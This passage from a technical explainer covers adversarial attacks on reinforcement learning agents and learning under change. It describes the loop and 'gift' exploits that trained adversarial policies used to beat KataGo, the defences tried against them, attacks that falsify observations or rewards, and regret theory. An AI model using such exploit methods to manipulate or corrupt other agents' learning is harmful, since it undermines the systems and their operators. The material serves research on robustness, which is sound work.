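The best attack on a fixed policy, using any combination of the four surfaces, is the solution of another MDP. This MDP is only polynomially larger than the original, so standard algorithms can solve it efficiently. But even approximating the best defence is NP-hard when the attacker can falsify observations. If the agent sees the true state, the best defence is also efficient to compute in many cases.

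Defences against falsified observations and altered actions differ partly because of when the attacker moves. An attacker who falsifies an observation moves before the agent picks its action, so the agent can gain by randomising. An attacker who alters the action has already seen it. McMahan and colleagues show that randomising then gains nothing, and the defender can work backwards from the last step and pick the best single action at each step.

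On the lava grid, the robot following the calculated defence passes between the two unmonitored regions and still earns 3. This worked because the robot knew where the attacker could act and an equally short route happened to lie outside the attacker's reach. McMahan and colleagues acknowledge that even an optimal defence may be of little use against an attacker that is too powerful, and they recommend better detection to limit what the attacker can do.

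### Opponents that win by playing strangely

In the board game Go, the rules define every move an attacker can make. No opponent could exploit a program that played perfectly, but the game is far too large for anyone to compute perfect play. Go also lets researchers settle whether strange opponents beat only weak agents, which Gleave's experiments left open because the simulated humanoids played below human level.

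*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which learned by playing against itself. The attacker trained against a frozen copy of KataGo, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won over 99% of games when KataGo played without search, and over 97% when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level. The attacker was a poor player that amateurs could beat.

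The researchers found two exploits. The first involved passing, and they patched it by hand, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. In the second, which has lasted much longer, the attacker leads KataGo to form a loop of stones, then surrounds and captures the loop while KataGo misjudges the danger. Human experts learned this attack and used it to consistently beat several top programs.

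David Wu, who created KataGo, explains the likely cause in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. Go players use rules of thumb about the small enclosed spaces that keep a group of stones alive, and those rules fail when the group forms a loop. Loops are rare in games a program plays against itself, so the network applies what it learned from ordinary groups and gets the answer wrong.

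From December 2022, Wu started a small share of KataGo's training games from positions with such loops, 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. This worked well against the original attacker, and by May 2023 a KataGo network playing without search won 94.1% of 2,000 games against it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against later versions. They also built two defences. One put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat it and it learned to beat the attacker. The other replaced KataGo's type of network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

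The table gives the attackers' win rates. "Visits" measure how much the defending program searches before each move, and 64 visits are enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level.

| Defence | Original attacker | Attackers trained against the defended program |
|---|---|---|
| Loop positions in KataGo's training | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 network; 56% at 65,536 visits against the May 2024 network |
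| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | A few per cent at most | 81% at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096 for one attacker; 42% at 65,536 visits for another |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

Nearly all the successful attackers still used loops. An exception was the "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The gift attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. It was trained with 6% as much computing power as KataGo.

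The defences made attacks harder, and so did more search. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this work by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the attacker with a 65% win rate at 4,096 visits won only 27% at 65,536. Training these attackers also takes a lot of computing, though much less than training KataGo. The one that won 81% of games needed about 500 days on a single graphics processor just to win over 60% at 256 visits. It also needed a frozen copy of its opponent to practise against.

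To explain why the training generalised so badly, KataGo's developer pointed out in the online discussion of *Beyond the Board* that there are many kinds of loop. Loops differ in size, in whether the stones inside can survive, and in how many free points each group has left, and these features can combine in many ways. An attacker needs to find only one kind that the program misjudges. By contrast, a human beginner can learn the general idea from a few examples.

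### The position in 2025 and 2026

Later work has done more to change the networks than to settle the problem. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024; IJCAI 2025) combined transformer layers with the older kind. In 24 games from the original attack on KataGo, the mixed network read loops better, and what the paper calls the attack probability fell from 70.44% to 23.91%. But nobody had trained an attacker against the new network, so by the test at the start of this section, the result is evidence about unusual positions rather than about attackers.

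KataGo has since moved to transformers. According to its project log, the first official release to support them came in July 2026, its training games switched to them that August, and the new models are stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. The log covers playing strength and speed but has no results against trained attackers. The losses of Tseng and colleagues' transformer show that using a transformer is not a sufficient defense by itself, but that model was different and weaker, so the 2026 networks would not necessarily lose too. In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that added examples have corrected the vast majority of the positions KataGo used to misjudge, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved".

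Players still talk about the weakness. According to the Chinese news report *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (凤凰网, August 2026), former world champion Ke Jie told livestream viewers that people can now beat the best programs by pretending to play badly, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. The report includes no game records, so it is weaker evidence than the experiments.

강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, reports that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, with a two-stone head start, beat KataGo two games to one in July. Ordinary matches like these show how large a handicap a great player needs, but not what an opponent trained to find KataGo's mistakes could do.

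In games other than Go, too, agents of similar playing strength can differ in how well they resist attack. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026) compared agents for a competitive card game. Agents that were closely matched head-to-head came out 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. The size of this difference is uncertain because the experiment used only one training run per defence.

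### Why the attack has to come after the defence

All three Go defences would have looked successful if the researchers had tested them only against the original attacker. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the agent and its defence. Testing without one shows how the agent copes with a fixed list of unusual situations, which is useful, but the attacker in the threat model would also try others.

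Researchers proposed defensive distillation as a universal defence for image classifiers. It trains a second network to copy the first one's probabilities, which smooths the second network's decisions. Schott and colleagues recount that better attacks also got past this defence, including some that didn't use the network's gradients.

A failed adaptive attack is also weak evidence of security, because the attacker may just have trained badly. In the nine-round Go experiment, the attackers from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the versions of KataGo they had trained to beat, but the attacker from round nine, which trained for longer, beat all of those versions. Tseng and colleagues also started some attackers from an early version of the attacker that had not yet learned to use loops, so that they might find something new, and one of them found the gift attack.

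No finite set of attacks can prove that a program is safe, so Tseng and colleagues measure how hard it is to beat. They ask whether an opponent can make the program commit blunders that a human wouldn't, how much computing power it takes to train a winning attacker, and whether the program can protect itself by searching longer. The last two questions can be answered with numbers, which a developer can compare with the resources of a likely attacker. None of the defended programs was as good as a human at avoiding such blunders.

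Defending against fixed attacks took little computing power, which gives Tseng and colleagues some hope. If researchers could generate a large enough variety of attacks, training against all of them might leave attackers no new ones to find. The obstacle is the computing power needed to find the attacks, which in the nine-round experiment was 18 times that needed to learn to resist them. Tseng and colleagues also suggest letting the defender keep learning while attackers probe it. Attackers would then have no frozen copy to practise on, but the defender could learn false lessons from them.

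## Two standards for measuring a learner's losses

An agent that keeps learning while in use makes mistakes as it finds out what works. Regret measures the cost of those mistakes: it is the reward a learner loses compared with a stated benchmark strategy. Most of the theory concerns multi-armed bandits, such as the delivery agent's choice between two routes. If there are K arms, μ_k(t) is again the mean reward of arm k in round t, and a_t is the arm the learner picks, its regret over T rounds is:

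Regret = B − E[Σ μ_{a_t}(t)], summed over t = 1, …, T

B is the benchmark's total reward. There are two common choices for it:

Static benchmark: B = max_k Σ μ_k(t)

Dynamic benchmark: B = Σ max_k μ_k(t)

The static benchmark is the total from the best single arm, picked in hindsight and kept for the whole period. The dynamic benchmark is the total from picking the best arm in every round.

Suppose snow lowers Route A's reliability from 0.9 to 0.6 on 100 days of the year, while Route B stays at 0.7. Taking Route A every day would average 298.5 on-time deliveries a year and taking Route B would average 255.5, so the static benchmark is 298.5. Taking the more reliable route each day would average 308.5, which is the dynamic benchmark. If the delivery agent averages 303, its regret is 5.5 by the dynamic benchmark and −4.5 by the static one. Static regret can be negative because a learner that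 switches routes at the right times can do better than either route alone.

### Three rounds and three arms

Chen, Yang and Zhang (2022), in *Bridging Adversarial and Nonstationary Multi-armed Bandit*, connect the two benchmarks with a switch budget S, which limits how often the benchmark may change arms. A budget of 1 allows no switch, a budget of 2 allows one switch, and so on. Their example has these mean rewards:

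| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Arm 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Arm 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With a budget of 1, the benchmark has to keep the same arm throughout and earns 1, whichever arm it is. With a budget of 2, it can start with arm 1 and switch to arm 2 for the last two rounds, which earns 2. With a budget of 3, it can take the paying arm in every round and earns 3.

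A learner that picks arms at random earns 1 on average here. Its regret is therefore 0, 1 or 2, depending on the budget, although its behaviour and reward are the same in all three cases.

The switch budget describes the standard, while the variation budget V limits how much the environment changes. Chen and colleagues give the example of a firm setting prices in a new market. An ambitious firm might compare its profit over a month with what it would have earned by charging the best price each day. A more cautious firm might compare its profit with what the best single price for the month would have earned.

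### Why the harder problem has the smaller regret

In the adversarial bandit, the rewards may change in any way, and theorists usually measure regret against the static benchmark. The best possible regret is about √(KT). In the non-stationary bandit, the changes must stay within a variation budget V, and the benchmark is dynamic. Besbes and colleagues proved that the best possible regret there is about (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3). Both rates leave out constants and logarithms. They are sublinear (they grow more slowly than T), so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero as long as V stays fixed.

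Over a million rounds, ignoring K and V, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. Chen and colleagues explain that the adversarial problem, which allows unlimited change, is harder to learn but has the smaller regret because its benchmark is much weaker.

An extended version of the three-arm example shows how much weaker the static benchmark can be. Suppose that in each of 900 rounds, one of the three arms, drawn at random, gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. No learner can predict the draw, so every learner earns 300 on average. The best single arm in hindsight, which is simply the luckiest, earns about 315. The dynamic benchmark, which uses the winning arm in every round, earns 900. The learner's regret is therefore about 15 against the static benchmark and 600 against the dynamic one.

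EXP3, a well-known algorithm for the adversarial bandit, keeps a weight for each arm. It usually picks arms with probability proportional to their weights, but sometimes picks one uniformly at random. After each reward, it raises the weight of the arm it picked, and raises it more if that arm was unlikely to be picked, to make up for trying such arms less often. The randomness is essential because a deterministic learner choosing between two arms could face a sequence of rewards that is always 0 for the arm it picks and 1 for the other. The learner would get no reward, while one of the arms would give a reward of 1 in at least half the rounds.

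The T^(2/3) rate comes from a general form of the 64-round example that Besbes and colleagues use to illustrate variation. The T rounds now form batches of Δ rounds, and the good arm in each batch has a mean of 1/2 + ε instead of 0.75, while the others stay at 1/2. For a fixed number of arms, the argument runs as follows:

1. If ε is about 1/√Δ, the learner can't reliably identify the good arm before the batch ends. It loses about Δ × 1/√Δ = √Δ per batch.
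2. There are T/Δ batches, so the total loss is about T/√Δ. Shorter batches therefore hurt the learner more.
3. Each new batch uses about ε of the variation budget. The total, T/Δ^(3/2), can't exceed V, so the shortest possible batch is about (T/V)^(2/3) rounds.
4. Putting this length into T/√Δ gives V^(1/3) T^(2/3).

With a million rounds and V = 1, this means 100 batches of 10,000 rounds, with a loss of about 100 in each batch and 10,000 in total. A learner can come close to this rate by restarting EXP3 from scratch after each batch. Without the restarts, EXP3's low static regret would not guarantee low dynamic regret, because the best single arm may do much worse than the dynamic benchmark.

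### How many switches matter

Chen and colleagues found that the best possible regret depends on whether the switch budget is above or below a threshold:

S* = K^(−1/3) V^(2/3) T^(1/3)

Below S*, the regret is about √(KST), which grows with the switch budget and does not depend on V. Above S*, it is about (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3), which does not depend on the switch budget. The two expressions are equal at the threshold. For example, with 8 arms, a variation budget of 8 and a million rounds, S* is 200:

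| Switch budget | Approximate best regret |
|---|---|
| 1 (static benchmark) | 2,800 |
| 50 | 20,000 |
| 200 (threshold) | 40,000 |
| 1,000,000 (dynamic benchmark) | 40,000 |

The threshold is also the number of batches in the worst case that Besbes and colleagues constructed. The variation budget allows only about that many changes of the best arm that are both large enough to matter and hard enough to detect, so letting the benchmark switch more often than that makes little difference.

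### When each benchmark misleads

The dynamic benchmark can make an optimal learner look bad. Liu and colleagues show this with a bandit in which arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and a hidden coin toss each round decides whether arm 2 does. No learner can do better than always picking arm 1, which earns 80 over 100 rounds on average. The dynamic benchmark is what someone who knew each toss would earn by picking arm 2 after heads and arm 1 after tails, which averages 90. The optimal learner's regret therefore keeps growing by an average of 10 every 100 rounds.

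The static benchmark can make a poor learner look good. Suppose the coin keeps its value for thousands of rounds at a time. A good learner can choose arm 2 while it gives a reward and arm 1 otherwise, earning close to 90 per 100 rounds. A learner that never leaves arm 1 earns 80, yet its static regret over a long period is zero.

Sometimes the best single arm is the right target even though conditions vary. Qin and Russo (2023), in *Adaptive Experimentation in the Presence of Exogenous Nonstationary Variation*, imagine a week-long test of several layouts for an app's home page. People use the app differently on Monday morning and Friday evening, but the company wants one layout to keep afterwards, so a learner that switched layouts every day to match the dynamic benchmark would not meet its needs. In a simulation with 100 users a day, a standard bandit method that assumed unchanging behaviour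 failed to gather the information it needed to choose well by the end of the week. Their method, which allowed for the day of the week, found a nearly optimal layout.

### What "adversarial" means in this theory

In bandit theory, "adversarial" means that the sequence of rewards can be arbitrary, whether or not an attacker chose it. The usual model has an oblivious adversary, which fixes every reward before the first round. Snow, a change in fashion, or roadblocks that a rival planned before the first round could all produce such a sequence, so a guarantee for the adversarial bandit covers all three.

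This protection is useful but narrower than the name suggests. It does not ensure that the learner tracks change, because the learner is compared with the best single arm. It does not ensure security either, because regret excludes any damage that also affects the benchmark. If a rival blocked both roads completely every morning, no parcel would arrive on time, and the agent's regret would be zero by either benchmark.

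A learner can also have low regret while an attacker controls its choices. Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, distinguish the "environmental adversary" of the theory from an attacker who alters the rewards before they reach the learner. They prove that such an attacker can make any adversarial-bandit algorithm with sublinear regret choose an arm of the attacker's choice in nearly every round, while changing the rewards by a total amount that is also sublinear.

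### Meeting both standards at once

Qian and Wei (2026), in *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses*, point out that a learner aiming for low static regret should keep old data and explore little, whereas one aiming for low dynamic regret should forget old data and explore more. With two arms and a million rounds divided into 100 stretches of constant rewards, the first learner would try the apparently worse arm about once in 1,000 rounds and the second about once in 100.

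It seems natural to want one learner that does well by every benchmark. The switch budget affects only how people judge the learner, not the rewards it receives, so Chen and colleagues expected that a good learner might not need to know the budget. Their algorithm does need to know it, and they left open whether another algorithm could do without it.

Whether one algorithm can be optimal for different switch budgets at once depends on whether the adversary can react. *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits* (2021) proved that no algorithm can do this against an adaptive adversary, meaning one that responds to the learner's past choices. Qian and Wei extended the result to rewards without noise, using a simple example. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 1/2. Arm 2 usually gives 0, but occasionally gives 1 for a stretch of rounds. A learner that tries arm 2 at the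 wrong time loses 1/2. If the sequence is fixed, a learner that finds a good stretch can stay with arm 2 and make up for what it lost while searching. An adaptive adversary ends the stretch as soon as the learner finds it, so the learner loses reward by exploring and gains almost nothing. If the learner explores less, the adversary lets the good stretches run and the learner misses them.

In this example, the product of the static and dynamic regret is at least of order S × T, where S now limits how many times the rewards may change. With S = 100 and T = 1,000,000 rounds, a learner that keeps its static regret near 1,000 must have dynamic regret of around 100,000, compared with 10,000 for a learner that minimizes only dynamic regret.

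Against an oblivious adversary, Qian and Wei showed that a learner can do well by both benchmarks if the rewards are noiseless and the learner is given the number of times they change. Zhang (2026), in *Toward Optimal Switching Regret for Multi-Armed Bandits with Oblivious Adversary*, removed both conditions. Zhang's algorithm starts with a main learner that changes its choices slowly. Auxiliary learners check, over periods of many lengths, whether a single arm would have done better. When they find enough improvement, the main learner restarts and learns twice as fast. The algorithm's regret is within a factor of about log⁴ T of the best possible for every number of switches.

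That factor is so large that, with two arms, no switches and an assumed constant of 1, the bound falls below the largest possible loss only when T reaches hundreds of billions. The result settles what is possible in theory but does not yet give a useful guarantee for an application such as a delivery service.

### An opponent who reacts

Against an opponent who reacts, ordinary regret becomes misleading. Suppose the rival can slow both roads, and does so on the morning after the van takes Route A. The agent's chances of arriving on time are then:

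| | Van takes Route A today | Van takes Route B today |
|---|---|---|
| Van took Route A yesterday | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Van took Route B yesterday | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Over a year, always taking Route B brings about 256 on-time deliveries, compared with about 219 for always taking Route A, so Route B is the better rule. But ordinary regret ranks Route A higher, because it keeps the learner's real history and changes only today's choice. An agent that always takes Route A has zero regret, because Route B would have been worse on each slowed morning. An agent that always takes Route B has a regret of about 73, because Route A looks better by 0.2 on each clear morning.

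Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed policy regret to correct this. Let r_t(a₁, …, a_t) be the reward in round t, which may depend on every choice so far. For a benchmark that always picks arm y, the two measures are:

Ordinary regret = max_y E[Σ r_t(a₁, …, a_{t−1}, y) − r_t(a₁, …, a_t)]

Policy regret = max_y E[Σ r_t(y, …, y) − r_t(a₁, …, a_t)]

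The first measure describes an impossible situation, in which the benchmark's choices differ from the learner's but the opponent still reacts to the learner's. Policy regret compares the learner's loss with what it would have been if the learner had picked y from the start and the opponent had reacted to that. By this measure, always taking Route A has a regret of about 37 and always taking Route B has a regret of zero. The two measures are equal if the opponent is oblivious.

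Arora and colleagues also point out that a learner can lower its ordinary regret by provoking the opponent. If some action always leads the opponent to make every option equally bad in the next round, repeating that action keeps regret low because no alternative appears better.

### When low policy regret is impossible

No learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adaptive opponent. The proof uses an opponent whose later rewards depend only on the learner's first move. In the first round, any learner picks some arm with probability p greater than zero. If it picks that arm, the opponent gives a reward of 0 on every arm in all later rounds, and otherwise it gives a reward of 1. The learner loses about p × T in reward on average, whereas a benchmark that always picked another arm would have lost nothing. The learner's ordinary regret is zero, because all the arms give the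 same reward in each round.

The learner can do better against an opponent with limited memory, whose rewards depend only on the learner's current action and its previous m actions. Arora and colleagues have the learner repeat each action for a batch of τ rounds, with τ greater than m, and learn only from the batch's average reward. After the first m rounds of a batch, the opponent remembers only the current action, so the rewards are the same as if the learner had always picked it.

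Longer batches give the learner cleaner evidence but fewer chances to learn. The best compromise is a batch length τ of about T^(1/3), which gives policy regret of about T^(2/3). For a million rounds, the learner would hold each choice for about 100 rounds.

Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013), in *Bandits with Switching Costs*, proved that no learner can improve on this rate in general, even if the opponent's only reaction is to impose a penalty whenever the learner changes arms. In their construction, the rewards of all the arms rise and fall together, and one arm is always slightly better. A learner that stays with one arm can't tell a good arm from a good period, so it has to switch to find out, and each switch incurs the penalty. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) reports that if the learner sees every arm's reward, the rate falls to √T for switching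 penalties, but not for all opponents with short memories.

The non-stationary bandit also has a T^(2/3) rate when V is fixed, but there the learner loses reward because its information goes out of date. With switching fees, it loses reward even if the same arm is best throughout, because it must switch arms to gather information and each switch incurs a fee.

Policy regret is harder to control in a Markov game, which is an MDP with a second player whose actions also affect the rewards and the next state. In *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024) identify three obstacles. If the opponent has unlimited memory, policy regret can again grow in proportion to T, which here is the number of episodes. If the opponent has no memory but changes its behaviour arbitrarily between episodes, the number of episodes the learner needs can grow exponentially with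 episode length. Even if the opponent has a short memory and a fixed rule for responding, the learner may have to try almost every policy. With 2 actions, 10 states and 10 steps per episode, there are 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10³⁰.

Learning becomes feasible if the opponent also responds to similar policies in similar ways, because each trial then gives information about many other policies. Under that condition, Nguyen-Tang and Arora achieve policy regret of about √T. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends this rate to players who see only part of the state and proves that no algorithm can improve on its dependence on T. Regret in these results can fall below the T^(2/3) limit for bandits because the opponent's response rule stays fixed, whereas Dekel and colleagues also let the rewards drift.

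In one of Arora's examples, human drivers adjust to a self-driving car, and it is reasonable to assume that they respond similarly to similar policies. An attacker who has found a single exploitable mistake is less likely to respond this way, because a small update that removes the mistake could make the attacker do something completely different.

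## Methods for keeping up with a changing environment

The restarted version of EXP3 keeps up with change by discarding everything it has learned at fixed intervals. Other methods drop old data gradually, restart only when they detect a change, recognise the present conditions from recent experience, or extrapolate a trend. Developers can also train a single policy on many different simulations and leave it fixed. Each approach relies on some regularity in how the environment changes.

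### Forgetting old data

A learner with a sliding window uses only its last w observations. A discounting learner keeps every observation but multiplies each one's weight by a factor γ, slightly below 1, at every step. The weights add up to at most 1/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.94 the learner relies on the equivalent of about 17 observations.

The window has to be long enough to average out chance and short enough to leave out stale data. Suppose snow is lowering Route A's reliability from 0.9 to 0.6 by 0.01 a day, and the delivery agent hears every day whether a parcel sent that way arrived on time. It estimates today's reliability as the average of the last w results. With a reliability of about 0.75, the variance due to chance is 0.75 × 0.25 / w. The average result is also about w/2 days old, so the estimate is too high by about 0.005w. Together:

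Expected squared error ≈ 0.19/w + (0.005w)²

| Window | Typical error from chance | Error from stale data | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| 16 days | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 30 days | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The best window here is about 16 days. If the snow built up ten times more slowly, the best window would be about 72 days. The agent usually doesn't know how fast conditions are changing, so it can't calculate the best window in advance.

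A long window delays the response to a sudden change. If a landslip lowers Route A from 0.9 to 0.6 overnight, Route A's average doesn't fall below Route B's 0.7 until about two thirds of the window comes from after the landslip. That takes about 11 days with the 16-day window and 48 days with the 72-day one.

Using a fixed length limits performance even when the length is well chosen. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, divide T rounds into L stretches within which nothing changes. They point out that fixed windows, fixed discounts and fixed restart periods give dynamic regret of about L^(1/3) T^(2/3) at best, even if the learner knows L. For example, a learner that restarts every w rounds incurs about T/√w regret in total from learning from scratch, as with the batches for EXP3. A change partway through a period can spoil up to w rounds,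 which adds about Lw. The two terms balance when w is (T/L)^(2/3), which gives the regret above.

With a million rounds (T) and 10 stretches (L), the regret is about 21,500. A learner that restarted exactly when the environment changed would have a regret of only about √(LT), or 3,200.

### Detecting a change and restarting

To get the smaller figure, the learner has to detect the changes. It will soon notice if an action it uses regularly starts to yield less reward, but it may never notice that an action it has abandoned now yields more. For example, a delivery agent that settled on Route B in January because of snow on Route A won't find out that the snow has melted if it never tries Route A again.

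Wei and Luo's answer is MASTER, a program that wraps around an existing learning algorithm and needs no information about how much or how often the environment changes. The algorithm must have low regret in a fixed environment. It must also supply an optimistic estimate of the best reward available, which in a fixed environment is very unlikely to be too low. MASTER works as follows:

1. It divides time into blocks that double in length.
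2. Within each block it starts fresh copies of the learner at random times, with lifetimes of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. In a block of 1,024 rounds there are 64 slots for a 16-round copy. If the learner's regret grows like √t, each slot gets a copy with probability √(16/1,024) = 1/8.
3. In each round, the copy with the shortest lifetime makes the decision and the others pause. New copies try every action again, so short ones can reveal large changes quickly and longer ones can reveal smaller changes.
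4. MASTER restarts everything if a copy earns far more than the lowest optimistic estimate in the block, which means that something has improved. It also restarts if the average reward falls far below the estimates, which means that something has got worse.

Wei and Luo gave a bound on the dynamic regret that leaves out logarithms and the size of the problem:

min{√(LT), Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √T}

Δ is the total variation. In an episodic MDP, each round is one episode, and Δ covers changes in both rewards and dynamics. For an MDP without resets, MASTER also requires as input how long it can take to get from one state to another.

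The tests turned out to require too much evidence. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) worked out the constants in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a copy can't earn more than 1 above the estimate, but in a run of T rounds the test for improvements requires a margin of at least 54(log₂ T + 1) ln T / √T, which is about 15.6 for a million rounds. This test can't trigger in a run of fewer than 1.24 billion rounds. The regret bound guarantees nothing until T exceeds 4 × 10¹⁴, because until then it is larger than T.

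In simulations with five arms and 100,000 rounds, MASTER reported no changes in any setting and performed much like an algorithm that restarts at random. A standard change detector reported 8.3 changes on average when there were 10 of moderate size, but only 1.2 when a new arm barely overtook the old best one.

In *DARLING*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026) then found an error in MASTER's proof. The proof treats the random starts of the copies as independent of when a block ends, but the tests can end a block early depending on which copies ran. The researchers know of no way to repair the argument. The bound may still be true, but it no longer has a valid published proof. This matters most for MDPs, because earlier algorithms specialised for bandits had already reached √(LT) by other means.

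Newer methods test the data directly for changes. The generalised likelihood ratio test splits a record of rewards at every possible point and compares the averages before and after. It reports a change if the difference at any split is too large to attribute to chance. The number of observations it needs grows with the noise divided by the square of the change. For the same noise, a fall of 0.02 takes about 225 times as many observations to detect as a fall of 0.3.

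*Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines such a detector with an ordinary bandit algorithm and forced exploration. The learner tries each action in a chosen set once, lets the bandit algorithm decide for a while, and repeats. With two routes and an exploration rate of 0.1, the delivery agent would make one forced trip on each route every 20 mornings. The method beat its competitors in nine kinds of bandit problem.

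It is less clear how much forced exploration a learner needs. In the 2024 simulations, detectors without forced exploration did better than the one that used it, probably because the underlying algorithms still tried other arms occasionally.

### When the detector misses a change

A missed change can hide the next one. Suppose Route A's reliability is 0.9 for 20 days, 0.6 for the next 20 and 0.75 after that. If the detector misses the first change, its reference data combine the first two periods and average 0.75. The average is then the same before and after day 40, so comparing the two shows no difference.

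Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi (2026), in *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points*, call this endogenous confounding, because the learner causes the problem by failing to discard old data. The usual theory rules it out by assuming that changes are large and far apart. They drop that assumption and let the learner ignore changes that are too small or too brief to add much error. Their algorithm raises its threshold as the time since the last restart grows. With S changes, its total squared error grows at most like (S + 1) log T, which is close to the best possible.

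But their learner's task is easier than an agent's. It only has to predict a number, and it sees every observation, whereas the delivery agent sees only the results of the route it takes.

### Restarts in Markov decision processes

DARLING extends detection to episodic MDPs. At regular intervals it runs a probing episode, in which the agent acts at random. It records the reward and next state for each combination of state, action and step, and applies a detector to every record. If any detector finds a change, DARLING resets the learner and clears the records. The learner never trains on the probing data, so developers can use any learning algorithm that has good guarantees in a fixed environment.

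DARLING's dynamic regret is about √(SAH³NT) for S states, A actions, H steps per episode, N changes and T episodes. The DARLING paper also proves that no algorithm can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. The N changes divide the episodes into N + 1 stretches, and the learner may have to solve a different problem in each.

The table compares DARLING with earlier methods. RestartQ-UCB is a form of Q-learning that restarts on a fixed schedule. Q-learning stores an estimated value for each action in each state.

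| Method | Regret in terms of N and T | Conditions on the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| RestartQ-UCB | N^(1/3) T^(2/3) | The learner knows how much the environment changes |
| Double-Restart Q-UCB | N^(1/3) T^(2/3) + T^(3/4) | The learner needs no such knowledge |
| MASTER | √(NT) | The learner needs no such knowledge, but the proof has an error |
| DARLING | √(NT) | Changes are far apart, and random actions reach every state often enough |

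DARLING's conditions can be hard to meet. Suppose there are 4 actions, random actions reach a certain state at a given step in one episode out of 10, and DARLING uses one episode in 50 for probing. It then samples a given action in that state about once every 2,000 episodes. If a change affects only that action in that state and the detector needs 20 samples, detection takes about 40,000 episodes.

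Even so, DARLING did well in tests, almost none of which met these conditions. Gerogiannis and colleagues ran it for 50,000 episodes in 10 simulated environments, with up to 659 changes on average, or one every 76 episodes. It collected more reward than all the competing methods and also coped with gradual drift. The guarantee can't explain these results. The researchers built eight of the ten changing environments themselves, so independent tests would be useful.

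When RestartQ-UCB restarts, it resets each value in its table to the highest possible return, which makes the agent try everything again. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* keeps some of what the agent has learned by raising each learned value only by the most that the change could have added to it. For example, if the highest possible return is 10, the learned value is 2 and the change could have added at most 1, the new value is 3 rather than 10. This saves a lot of exploration, but the agent has to be given the variation budget.

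The same paper proposes restarting only when it is likely to pay. Let r_C be the agent's recent reward per period, r_B its best so far, r_L its reward during a period of learning, and n the number of periods left. The agent restarts if:

r_C · n < r_L + r_B · (n − 1)

If an agent currently earns a reward of 50 per period, has earned 80 at best, and would earn 20 during one period of relearning, a restart is worthwhile when more than two periods remain. This rule assumes that the agent can get back to its best reward. If a joint has permanently worn out, the agent may restart without improving its reward.

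These changes, with a third version that resets only some of the values, cut dynamic regret by 74% in randomly generated MDPs and by 91% in a hard-to-explore combination-lock puzzle.

### Recognising the current conditions

An agent that has met many conditions in training may be able to recognise the present ones without learning from scratch. Meta-learning trains an agent on a range of related tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one, either by updating its parameters a few times or by using its memory. In in-context reinforcement learning, all the adaptation comes from what the policy reads:

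π_θ(a | o, C), with θ fixed

Here o is the current observation and C is the context, which may hold recent actions and rewards, retrieved memories and summaries. Run and Ding describe a training method called algorithm distillation, in which developers record an ordinary learning algorithm as it improves, then train a model to continue such records. The model learns to imitate the improvement, so it can get better at a new task without changing its parameters.

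More context usually gives an agent more evidence in a fixed task, but some of that context may be out of date if the environment changes. Suppose the context holds 40 trips on Route A, with 27 of 30 on time before a landslip and 6 of 10 on time since. An agent that assumes the road has not changed uses all 40 trips, estimates a reliability of 33/40, or about 0.83, and stays on Route A. The last ten trips alone give an estimate of 0.6, which is worse than Route B.

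Discarding the oldest entries solves this problem but creates another if conditions recur. When snow returns, last January's trips are more useful to the agent than last week's. Run and Ding warn that methods for retrieving memories often look for similar or high-reward episodes, which may not be valid under current conditions. A search for the delivery agent's most successful trips on Route A would return the autumn ones when they are most misleading. The agent needs a way to judge which conditions each memory came from.

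To test how well an agent handles change, Run and Ding recommend measuring how quickly it recovers, how much stale context harms it, and whether it reuses old context when earlier conditions return.

Old solutions can also guide new learning. In *Demonstration-Guided Continual Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments*, Yang, Schukat and colleagues (2025) keep a library of action sequences from earlier policies. When the task changes, the agent tries the stored sequences and picks the one with the highest return. It follows that sequence for the first part of each episode and explores for the rest. The guided part shrinks as the new policy improves. The agent adds new sequences to the library when they beat the stored one.

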